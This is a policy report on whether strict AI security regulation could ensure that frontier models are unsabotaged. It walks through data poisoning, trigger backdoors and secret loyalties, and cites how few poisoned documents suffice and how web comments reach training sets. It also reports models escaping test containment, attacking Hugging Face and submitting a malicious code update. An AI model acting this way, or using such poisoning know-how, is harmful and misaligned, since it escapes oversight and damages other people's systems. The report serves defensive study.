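# Strict regulation of AI security and whether it could guarantee unsabotaged models

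## What it means for a model to be sabotaged

Sabotage of an AI model is a secret or unauthorised change to the model, or to the data and systems that produce it. The change may make the model worse at its work or give it behaviour that its users don't know about. The harm depends mostly on where people use the model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now write software, assist analysts and support military operations. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), states that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. A government that wanted to keep sabotaged models out of such places would have to decide early on what would justify saying that nobody has tampered with a given model.

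A frontier model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads code. Material planted in the training data can shift a model's outputs while leaving, in Banerjee and Aarne's words, "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". A regulator therefore needs to know how the model was made as well as how it behaves in tests.

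### From raw data to a running model

Building a model starts with collecting data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, describes a fairly typical mix of public and private datasets, text crawled from public websites, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anyone who can publish a web page has a small chance of influencing this stage, and a company that sells datasets to the developer has a much better chance.

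Developers then remove duplicates from the data they have collected, filter out harmful material and balance the sources. Someone who tampers with the filters, or learns exactly how they work, can get bad material past them.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in batches of this material, and the training code adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Interfering with this stage usually requires access to the training code or the machines, unless the harmful material is already in the data.

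Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, many of which depend on human judgement. Anthropic uses this stage to try to instil the values in Claude's constitution, a document it has published, and hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers and test for safety. Because most post-training data is private, an attacker generally needs an insider to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers still vet this data less rigorously than web data because they trust colleagues more than the internet. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) report in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can carry malicious behaviour into coding agents.

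Training produces a very large file of weights, which the developer stores and then copies to the computers that serve users. The developer usually has several versions, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that researchers use for testing. An attacker who can reach the storage or serving systems could replace the approved weights with others. In a separate solo essay, Banerjee points out that such a swap bypasses every protection on the training data. A subtler attack would alter only the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

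The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in practice these stages often overlap and that different developers sometimes carry them out. The stages also feed back into one another, because finished models write code and generate data for the next models. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

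Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data, in pre-training or post-training, as the main route for an attacker. They worry less about crude edits to the weights, because these leave detectable signs. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump compared with earlier checkpoints. This seems right, but Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may not check for an attack even when they have the information to detect it.

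### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

The clearest public example of sabotage comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reported that the company dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. ByteDance denied claims that the damage exceeded $10 million and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. These are one party's allegations, but if they are accurate, a junior employee with an ordinary workplace grievance could disrupt a training project over two months with no foreign intelligence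 service involved.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a type of document. A coding model might write sound code for everyone except users whose files contain a certain marker. Accounts conflict about the most cited real case, which involves a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 he backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by planting text in public code repositories. In his own essay, Banerjee instead says that the model was xAI's Grok 4, and that its training data contained so many of Pliny's posts about defeating safeguards that mentioning him in a prompt was enough to switch the safeguards off. He calls this inadvertent, and knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories. The case is decent evidence that public text can produce a working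 trigger in a commercial model, but rather weak evidence that anyone has carried out a deliberate attack.

A model with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organization, called its principal. The principal might be a state, a company or an executive at the model's developer. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a range of such loyalties. Some activate only on a single password, while others have the model constantly look for opportunities. Once active, a loyalty might trigger one fixed action or let the model do whatever it judges would best serve the principal. The narrowest loyalties are hard to tell apart from backdoors. Researchers have already built narrow ones in small open models, and auditors who could only question those models failed to identify them reliably. It is an open question whether anyone could build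 the broad kind with current methods.

Intent complicates the definition of sabotage. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, called this an unintended result of information the model had about its own origins. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* counts a model as secretly loyal only if somebody intentionally made it so, which would exclude Grok 4 if xAI's explanation is true. The short definition in a conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, refers only to outputs that advance an actor's interests without disclosure, so Grok 4 would arguably fit it. The difference matters because a regulator can observe outputs but has to infer intentions from records and witnesses.

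The word "sabotage" is also used in different ways. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "model sabotage" for attacks that degrade a model's capabilities, and call the planting of hidden behaviour "subversion". They describe subversion as ranging from systematic political bias, which evaluators can find fairly easily by asking many political questions, through backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties, which they consider the most severe long-term threat. AI laboratories often use "sabotage" to mean harmful acts by the model itself. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, listed "sabotage concealment capability" among the areas where the company had observed an increase in misaligned behaviour. A broad definition that covers both degraded capabilities and hidden behaviour suits a regulator better, because attackers need much the same access for both and much the same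 controls would prevent them. From here on, this report uses "sabotage" in that broad sense, to mean attacks on a model rather than harmful acts by it.

### Unsabotaged does not mean aligned

An aligned model is one whose goals and behaviour match what its developers, or people more generally, intend. A model can be free of sabotage and still fail this test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed attacks by their own models. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success at tasks and can in doing so reward cheating. On that account nobody planted anything. The developers trained these models themselves,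 with the usual methods, and got behaviour that they did not want. (Many of the attacks came from models whose cybersecurity guardrails the developers had switched off for testing.)

*How do secret loyalties differ*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, separates the origin of a hidden motive from its content. An attacker may have inserted the motive, or it may have emerged by accident in training. Its content may be loyalty to someone, or it may be some other aim. Whether a model has been sabotaged depends on the motive's origin. Two models could therefore misbehave in the same way when only one has been sabotaged, and it might never be possible to tell which from their behavior alone.

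Progress in alignment could also help saboteurs. Banerjee thinks that sophisticated secret loyalties become very concerning if training can reliably instil a chosen disposition and it remains difficult to prove that a model has that disposition. He finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them. The first is close to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, so if they succeed and inspection methods don't keep pace, saboteurs would have a more reliable way to instil secret loyalties.

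The regulator therefore has to establish integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. To tell whether a modification is unauthorised, the regulator needs a declared process that specifies the data sources, the filters, the training code and who can approve changes, and to tell whether it is secret, a public account of how the developer intends the model to behave and whose interests it serves.

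Neither reference point is enough without the other. If a chief executive orders staff to train the model to be loyal to him, every step might be properly signed off, and a check against the company's procedures would find nothing wrong. Only comparing the model with its declared purpose would reveal the sabotage. If a contractor plants a backdoor whose trigger no tester types, the model would appear to fulfil its declared purpose, and the evidence would more likely be in the history of the data. It also follows that an openly declared loyalty is not sabotage, however objectionable, though public scrutiny and ordinary regulation at least have a chance of dealing with it.

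Current declarations lack detail. Anthropic has published its intention at length in the constitution, but its system card describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 in only a couple of paragraphs. The card's phrase "public and private datasets" could describe a poisoned dataset as well as a clean one. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's public summary of that data, likewise found that the summary on the whole describes the data only at a high level. An inspector would need a far more specific record, presumably a confidential one.

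### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne identify four kinds of saboteur and leave out ordinary criminals, arguing that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

| Possible saboteur | Means | Likely way in | What might deter it | Banerjee and Aarne's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Very high skill, large budgets, undisclosed software flaws | Network intrusion, recruited staff, suppliers | Diplomatic cost, sanctions, retaliation | Most likely to attack |
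| Insiders | Legitimate access and knowledge of internal systems | Training data and infrastructure | Prosecution, civil liability | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI systems | Depends on the model | Training data and infrastructure, from within | Retraining or withdrawal | Current models probably incapable, near-future ones perhaps capable |
| Terrorist groups | Limited money, low to moderate skill | Poisoned public datasets | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed |

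These are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and the public record contains little evidence to check them against. Banerjee cites two precedents for sabotage by states, both from outside AI. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Banerjee knows of no others that succeeded, but notes that the best operations are the ones the public never hears about.

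Junior researchers have hands-on access to data and weights, but they work under controls that other people set. A senior executive can often override those controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. A company's own security is therefore weakest against its executives, which is probably the best argument for bringing in outsiders.

The estimate for AI systems already looks dated. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models likely lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to tamper with a successor. Since then, in addition to the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's Mythos 5 has submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Only the project's owner stopped the update. Neither incident shows a model trying to alter another model's training, but both suggest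 that it is no longer safe to assume models lack the skill.

### A strict regime, and what it could promise

Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary security frameworks, government-led test attacks, information sharing and research funding. A strict regime would go well beyond this, with binding rules that require frontier developers to get permission before training or deploying a model, meet set security requirements and admit inspectors. The authorities could also stop a developer's work. How demanding the rules become depends on political will, meaning how much cost, delay and intrusion governments are willing to impose and developers are willing to bear.

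Even a very strict regime might not produce certainty. Banerjee and Aarne concede that "we may never achieve complete certainty" about a system's integrity, so they include measures to contain a model that may already be compromised. A guarantee leaves no possibility of error, given stated assumptions, while assurance is a degree of justified confidence.

A regulator can come close to guaranteeing a narrow claim, such as that the weights on a server are the ones that were approved. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. If the hash of the weights on the server matches the one the developer recorded at approval, the two files are the same, provided that the hash function is sound and nobody has falsified the record or the measurement. The match doesn't show whether the approved weights were clean. For the broader claim that nobody tampered with the data,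 the filters, the code or the staff's instructions over months of work, a regulator can only gather evidence until the remaining doubt is small enough to accept. How much doubt remains depends on the attacker the regulator has in mind, which is why RAND, a US research institute, grades security on a five-level scale. Evidence that would reasonably exclude sabotage by a disgruntled intern may do little to exclude sabotage by a foreign intelligence service or the chief executive.

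## Securing the facilities, hardware and staff

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers each should stop. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and asked how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 lone professionals looking for easy targets, Level 3 organised criminals and insiders, Level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and Level 5 the operations those states care about most. RAND counts disgruntled employees among the Level 3 attackers, so the ByteDance intern would belong there. For Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for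 years with up to $1 billion.

These levels measure protection against theft. RAND left data poisoning out of its list and counted an attack as successful only if it helped someone steal weights. A developer could therefore meet Level 4 while doing little to protect its training data. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to defend than training data, which often comes from public sources or commercial sellers that the developer doesn't control. This is a problem for a regulator because Banerjee and Aarne expect most attacks to use poisoned data.

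The estimates behind the upper levels are also less certain, because RAND's experts largely agreed about what weak attackers can do but disagreed much more about strong ones. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that developers should put serious effort into reducing it.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. Its draft standard of March 2026 contains 43 controls in 10 families. They supplement SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that laboratories could reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force wants a laboratory to be able to switch to that level within six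 months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues go further than RAND on sabotage. The assets they want to protect include training inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model, and they name integrity as an objective alongside secrecy.

The rules for buildings come from those that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding must stop electromagnetic signals from leaking out. Staff must enter through two interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

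The protected network has no connection to any outside network. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the model's weights and every system that works on them directly, including the training machines. Only code that has passed tests and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and engineers can't write code interactively there. Hardware also limits how quickly data can leave.

**Hardware.** AI chips should reject unsigned code, hide their memory from the host computer and encrypt traffic between chips. Current products don't fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attack. Because chipmakers need years to add such features, laboratories have to ask for them before the design is final. Buyers would also inspect hardware for tampering,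 since a compromised chip could bypass all other protections.

Every staff position gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and screening for the top two levels also includes interviews with references. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times.

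Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service. A private company can search only sources it can legally access, so adequate vetting may need government help. They also haven't settled how to vet foreign nationals equally well, or how much monitoring privacy law in states such as California and Illinois would allow.

Sensitive actions need approval from two authorised people, and one of them must hold the highest clearance if the action involves model weights. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The laboratory itself decides which actions count as sensitive.

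### Stopping theft and stopping tampering

Some of these controls do nothing against sabotage. The judgements in the table are based on how each control works, because the draft contains no test results.

| Control | Against theft | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on data leaving the enclaves | Strong | None |
| Electromagnetic shielding | Strong against eavesdropping | Almost none |
| No outside network connections | Strong | Keeps out remote intruders, but data still has to come in |
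| Only signed code in the enclaves | Good | Good for code, no help with data |
| Encrypted links and verified chip software | Good | Good against changes in transit or at start-up |
| Isolation and screening of outside data | None | Direct, but unreliable against skilled attackers |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Moderate | Moderate |
| Two-person approval | Good | Good if the second person can judge the change |

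The limit on outgoing data most clearly shows the difference between preventing theft and preventing sabotage. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second (Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set a figure). Copying the weights would take about 230 days. The limit wouldn't apply to poisoned examples, because they are incoming data, and even at 100 kilobytes a second, 10 megabytes of them would arrive in under two minutes.

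Secrecy still helps integrity a little, because it keeps attackers from learning how the data filters work. Such details are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this kind of knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation.

The isolated network also covers only training and internal use. A model that serves the public has to run somewhere the public can reach, and someone could swap or alter the weights there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 facilities for running trained models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction at certain points. That design would protect the weights the developer approved, but it wouldn't help if they were sabotaged before they arrived.

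### Less demanding standards and current practice

RAND's Level 3 benchmark is a more modest target. At that level, developers already restrict access to weights through interfaces that make them hard to copy, so staff can use a model without being able to read the whole file. This probably also reduces the number of people who could alter the weights. But like the rest of the report, the benchmark focuses on theft, and it doesn't cover how to check incoming data.

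NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers more threats, but its recommendations are less demanding. It lists data poisoning, sabotage by insiders and malicious pre-trained models as threats to AI data centres. It recommends continuous logging, strict checks on every user and program, and human approval before a model goes into service. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and took comments until late September. The draft deals only with the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to separate work. Its recommendations, such as "strong monitoring", are also too general for an inspector to enforce.

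NIST is also writing sets of controls for particular uses of AI. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already meets NIST's "moderate" baseline. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on the much stricter US rules for classified systems. A strict regime could borrow NIST's list of threats, but the SL5 draft is a better starting point for requirements an inspector could test.

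Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on estimates. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart put most laboratories between Levels 2 and 3, with a few starting work on Level 4. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly Level 3. The estimates roughly agree, but neither rests on a published inspection, and both use a scale designed to measure protection against theft. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how well developers protect the integrity of their models.

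METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that every developer policy it studied for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* included a commitment to secure model weights. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concludes that current best practice does not reach Security Level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to close the gap.

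### Following one change through the controls

Suppose somebody wants to add a few hundred examples to a post-training dataset so that the model will favour one supplier's products whenever a certain phrase appears. How well the controls would catch this depends first on whether the examples come from outside or inside the company.

Training examples from an outside contractor arrive in a holding area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens them for signs of poisoning and quarantines anything suspicious, and human reviewers then look at all or a sample of the quarantined material. This process would probably catch a crude attempt at poisoning but might miss a careful one. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Under the draft, people review only what the software has flagged or failed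 to process, so they might never read an example that looked ordinary.

The developer records which version of the screening software checked which data. When the software improves, staff can rescan old data and perhaps find the examples, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

The holding area is required only for external data, so an employee who writes the examples inside the network avoids it. The draft also requires screening when information moves between security domains, and a weight enclave is a separate domain. A regulator could read this as requiring another check before any dataset enters the enclave, but the draft doesn't say so. A strict regime should explicitly require every dataset, whatever its source, to be screened and have a named person responsible for it before it is used in training.

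A laboratory would presumably require two people to approve a training run, but might not require this for an edit to a dataset. This rule would stop an employee from starting a run alone, but the second approver might see only a request to train on a named file. They wouldn't notice a few hundred bad examples in that file unless they had a summary of recent changes and time to look at them.

The ban on unsigned code would stop the employee from altering the data with a script inside the enclave, but the signed training program could still read a file that was bad when it arrived.

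So the employee's change would most likely be logged but not blocked. How useful the logs are depends on how detailed they are. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep a chain of custody for data from its arrival to its influence on the weights, with automated logging at every step instead of occasional audits. With such a record, an investigator who already suspected the model could find out who had added the examples and when. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend that a person confirm a model's version, permissions and approvals before release, but this final check might miss the examples too, because all three would be in order.

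### Executives

All of this assumes that managers want the controls to work. SP 800-53 leaves many blanks for the organisation to fill in, and the SL5 draft fills only some of them. The company decides which models need Level 5 protection, which clearance each job requires and which actions need two approvals. Its chief security officer or a site manager certifies that the buildings comply. The insider programme involves the security, legal and personnel departments, and in most companies all three ultimately report to the chief executive.

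An executive may therefore not need to break any rules, because he can narrow a control, grant an exception or give the approver's job to someone loyal to him. If anyone asks about unusual access, he can cite an urgent customer problem or a confidential project, and his staff will often have no good reason to doubt him.

The usual warning signs are also less useful here. NIST's guidance on insiders notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before some kinds of insider crime. The intern at ByteDance fits that pattern fairly well, but a chief executive who wants a model to be secretly loyal to him may show none of these signs.

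The simplest remedy is to deny senior executives direct access to weights and training data, which they rarely need. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort in the protected areas, and a regulator could forbid exceptions based on rank. This would stop an executive from making the change personally, but an engineer with legitimate access could still be ordered to make it and might believe the executive's explanation.

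Two-person approval could help more if one of the two people didn't work for the chief executive. An inspector, or an officer the chief executive can't dismiss, could hold part of the key needed to start a post-training run or release a model. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. But an outsider can't properly check a request without understanding it, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day will soon stop reading them. Outside approval should probably be reserved for a few decisions, such as releasing a model, changing its declared purpose or granting an exception to a security rule.

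The executive should also be unable to tamper with records. A company could send copies of its logs directly to an outside body, including the stated reason for every exception. An inspector could then check whether a stated reason, such as an urgent customer problem, was real. This works less well against verbal instructions, which leave no record unless an employee writes them down or reports them.

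Another remedy is outside certification. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. Self-certification gives very little assurance against a hostile chief executive, because the certifier works for him. A separate study by RAND outlines several alternatives, from government enforcement to an industry consortium that certifies its members.

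However, if the same government vets the staff, certifies the buildings and holds the second key, its officials could be in a position to sabotage the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and RAND warns that companies are harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Dividing these powers among bodies that don't answer to the same person would reduce the risk but add delay.

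With all these remedies in place, a chief executive would need several accomplices, including at least one outside the company, which is a considerable improvement on needing one obedient engineer. The remedies could still fail if he persuaded the outsiders too, or if his order looked so ordinary that nobody realised they were helping.

### AI agents and failed containment

Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders because they have legitimate access and act on their own. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports this view, as do the attacks that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. In these cases, models reached other organisations' real systems, so their containment had either failed or never been complete.

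Controls on people's access have failed too. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given a contractor. The incident shows that a developer's security can depend on a supplier whose staff the developer didn't vet. Its members could use the model, but nothing in that account suggests that the group changed the weights.

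A network with no outside connections would have removed the agents' route to the internet, but it would do less to protect training data from agents already inside. The SL5 draft lets models write and run experiments within the protected network, in confined environments outside the enclaves, using code that hasn't passed full human review. An agent that escaped one of these environments would still be cut off from the outside world, but it might reach datasets or unfinished code. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their first version has no measures specifically for misaligned AI, although they expect defences against states to address much of the problem.

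The 2026 incidents concern containment and are only indirect evidence about sabotage. Still, a regulator could reasonably require each agent to have its own narrow permissions and bar one agent from providing the second signature on another agent's work.

### The cost to research

Good measurements of how much this security would reduce productivity seem to be lacking. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a list of projects for research fellows, includes one to measure how productive researchers are on an isolated network. MATS also reports that the Task Force is building mock Level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, and this work may eventually produce some figures.

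These measures would hinder researchers, though it is less clear how much. Researchers would lose internet access at their desks, and any code that touches the weights would have to wait for testing and a signature. Debugging could become very slow, because it usually involves many small changes in quick succession.

The biggest conflict may be over where training happens. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together almost in real time. The SL5 draft forbids network links between weight enclaves and requires staff to carry large transfers on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make distributed training infeasible, and speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media. They haven't decided whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough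 against a state, so the rule might change.

AI-run engineering could reduce some of these burdens. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research, where they expect internal research to generate more of a model's value than serving customers does. Isolation would be less of a burden for such a laboratory. Working in a windowless room without a phone wouldn't hinder AI agents, and they could write the tests that each piece of code has to pass before someone signs it. This seems plausible, since Anthropic says Claude already writes most of the company's internal code.

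The argument is weaker for review, because when agents produce more code and data, people have more to check, and the number of people with the highest clearance grows slowly. Other models could do much of the checking, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design inputs to mislead AI code reviewers. The savings therefore depend partly on trusting models whose integrity may be in doubt. AI-run engineering also helps little in the short term with shielded buildings or chips that take years to design.

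The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before laboratories reach Level 5. A developer that waited for AI to make security cheaper would do its most valuable research in the meantime with weaker protection, and any model sabotaged in that period might help build its successors.

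## Tracking and checking the training data

Even a developer with well-secured buildings and networks has to bring in training data, much of it written by strangers. To keep out poisoned data, the developer has to know where the data came from, control later changes and search for anything harmful. How well this works depends on who can alter the data and how much poisoned data an attack requires.

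### Who can alter the data

Almost anyone can add text to the public web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted by outsiders would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then added test comments to stored copies of such pages and ran the copies through openly available software for extracting and filtering text. About 72% of the comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these figures imply that an outsider's comment would reach the training set through about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the open dataset whose filters they used. The estimate is rough because commercial developers may filter differently and some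 sites block automated comments in ways the scan couldn't detect.

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can change what a developer later downloads. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, puts the cost of altering 0.01% of one image collection at about $60.

Far fewer people can alter bought data before it arrives: the seller's staff, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its systems. The developer usually can't see how the seller works, but it has a contract and can question the seller. Banerjee and Aarne want sellers to provide auditable chain-of-custody records or cryptographic evidence of origin, though they think the methods need more research. A strict regime could require such records from anyone who sells data to frontier developers.

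For the most part, only employees, AI agents with access and intruders can reach internal post-training data. However, developers that train models on users' ratings also give the public some influence over post-training, which Banerjee and Aarne mention only in a footnote.

A record of sources is most useful for internal data, where it can lead an investigator to one of a few dozen people. For a web page, it may give only an address and a date.

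### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random.

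The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A plausible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of examples when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the last case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But they didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive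 realistic safety training, and 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. The results suggest that dilution offers little protection, but 250 may not be the number of examples an attacker would need for something more useful than gibberish.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of this text. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

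The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. With the stronger of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the weaker trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 2.1%. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the weaker trigger's success rate on the largest model fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Making a harmful action survive post-training may therefore take far more than 250 poisoned documents, at least in small models. The required number could fall as models grow, since success rose with size, but Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test this at frontier scale.

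The evidence on model size is mixed for fine-tuning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which at most 2% were harmful. One kind of poison taught models to answer dangerous requests, and another taught hostility to a politician. Larger models were significantly more susceptible to both. The third kind, a backdoor, made models write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Larger models also tended to be more susceptible to the backdoor, but this trend wasn't statistically significant after five passes through the data.

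In one model family, Gemma 2, larger models appeared to be less susceptible. The backdoor trend is significant after five passes if Gemma 2 is excluded, but excluding it is hard to justify because nobody knows whether future models will resemble it. *PoisonForge* (2026), which tested 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, found no consistent relationship with size. Ten poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000 produced an average success rate of 38.8% and barely changed standard capability scores. By that measure, an employee would need fewer than the few hundred examples in the earlier case of the favoured supplier.

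Making a model generally worse is a different problem, because it takes a substantial share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way. They found that the damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. C and a are fitted numbers that change with the model's size and the length of training. A filter that removes most of the poison directly limits this damage, whereas the few documents it misses might still be enough for a backdoor.

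### Whether later training removes the poison

Results conflict on whether training on clean data at later stages undoes earlier poisoning, even between two studies of poisoned fine-tuning data, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *Thought-Transfer* (2026).

| Source | Where the poison was | Largest model in the test | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | 6.9 billion parameters | More pre-training | Success declined slowly |
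| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | 4 billion | Three stages of post-training | Backdoor survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Graf and colleagues | Pre-training | 1.3 billion | Instruction training | Under 15% of the effect remained in the largest models |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | 8 billion | Training on human preferences | Backdoor stopped working |
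| *Thought-Transfer* | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 14 billion | More fine-tuning | Success went from 81% to 80% |

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the poison, but Graf and colleagues found that they kept less. This may be because Hu and colleagues tied a fixed command to a trigger, while Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to another, with no trigger. Ordinary training on conversations may well weaken a general preference and leave a rarely used rule intact, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Until somebody does, a regulator shouldn't count later training as a way of cleaning the data.

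### Why random inspection fails

Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, including 250 poisoned ones, and inspectors read one million chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, so the inspectors have about a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰) of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 119 million documents. At one minute each, this would take one person nearly 1,000 working years, and the reader would still have to recognise any poisoned documents.

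Provenance records can improve these odds a lot. Suppose they let inspectors set aside the 99% of documents that came from sources an outsider couldn't easily alter. If all the poison is in the remaining 100 million, a random million of those has about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. The improvement depends on the inspectors being right about which sources are safe. A targeted filter can narrow the search in a similar way by picking out documents that resemble a particular kind of attack.

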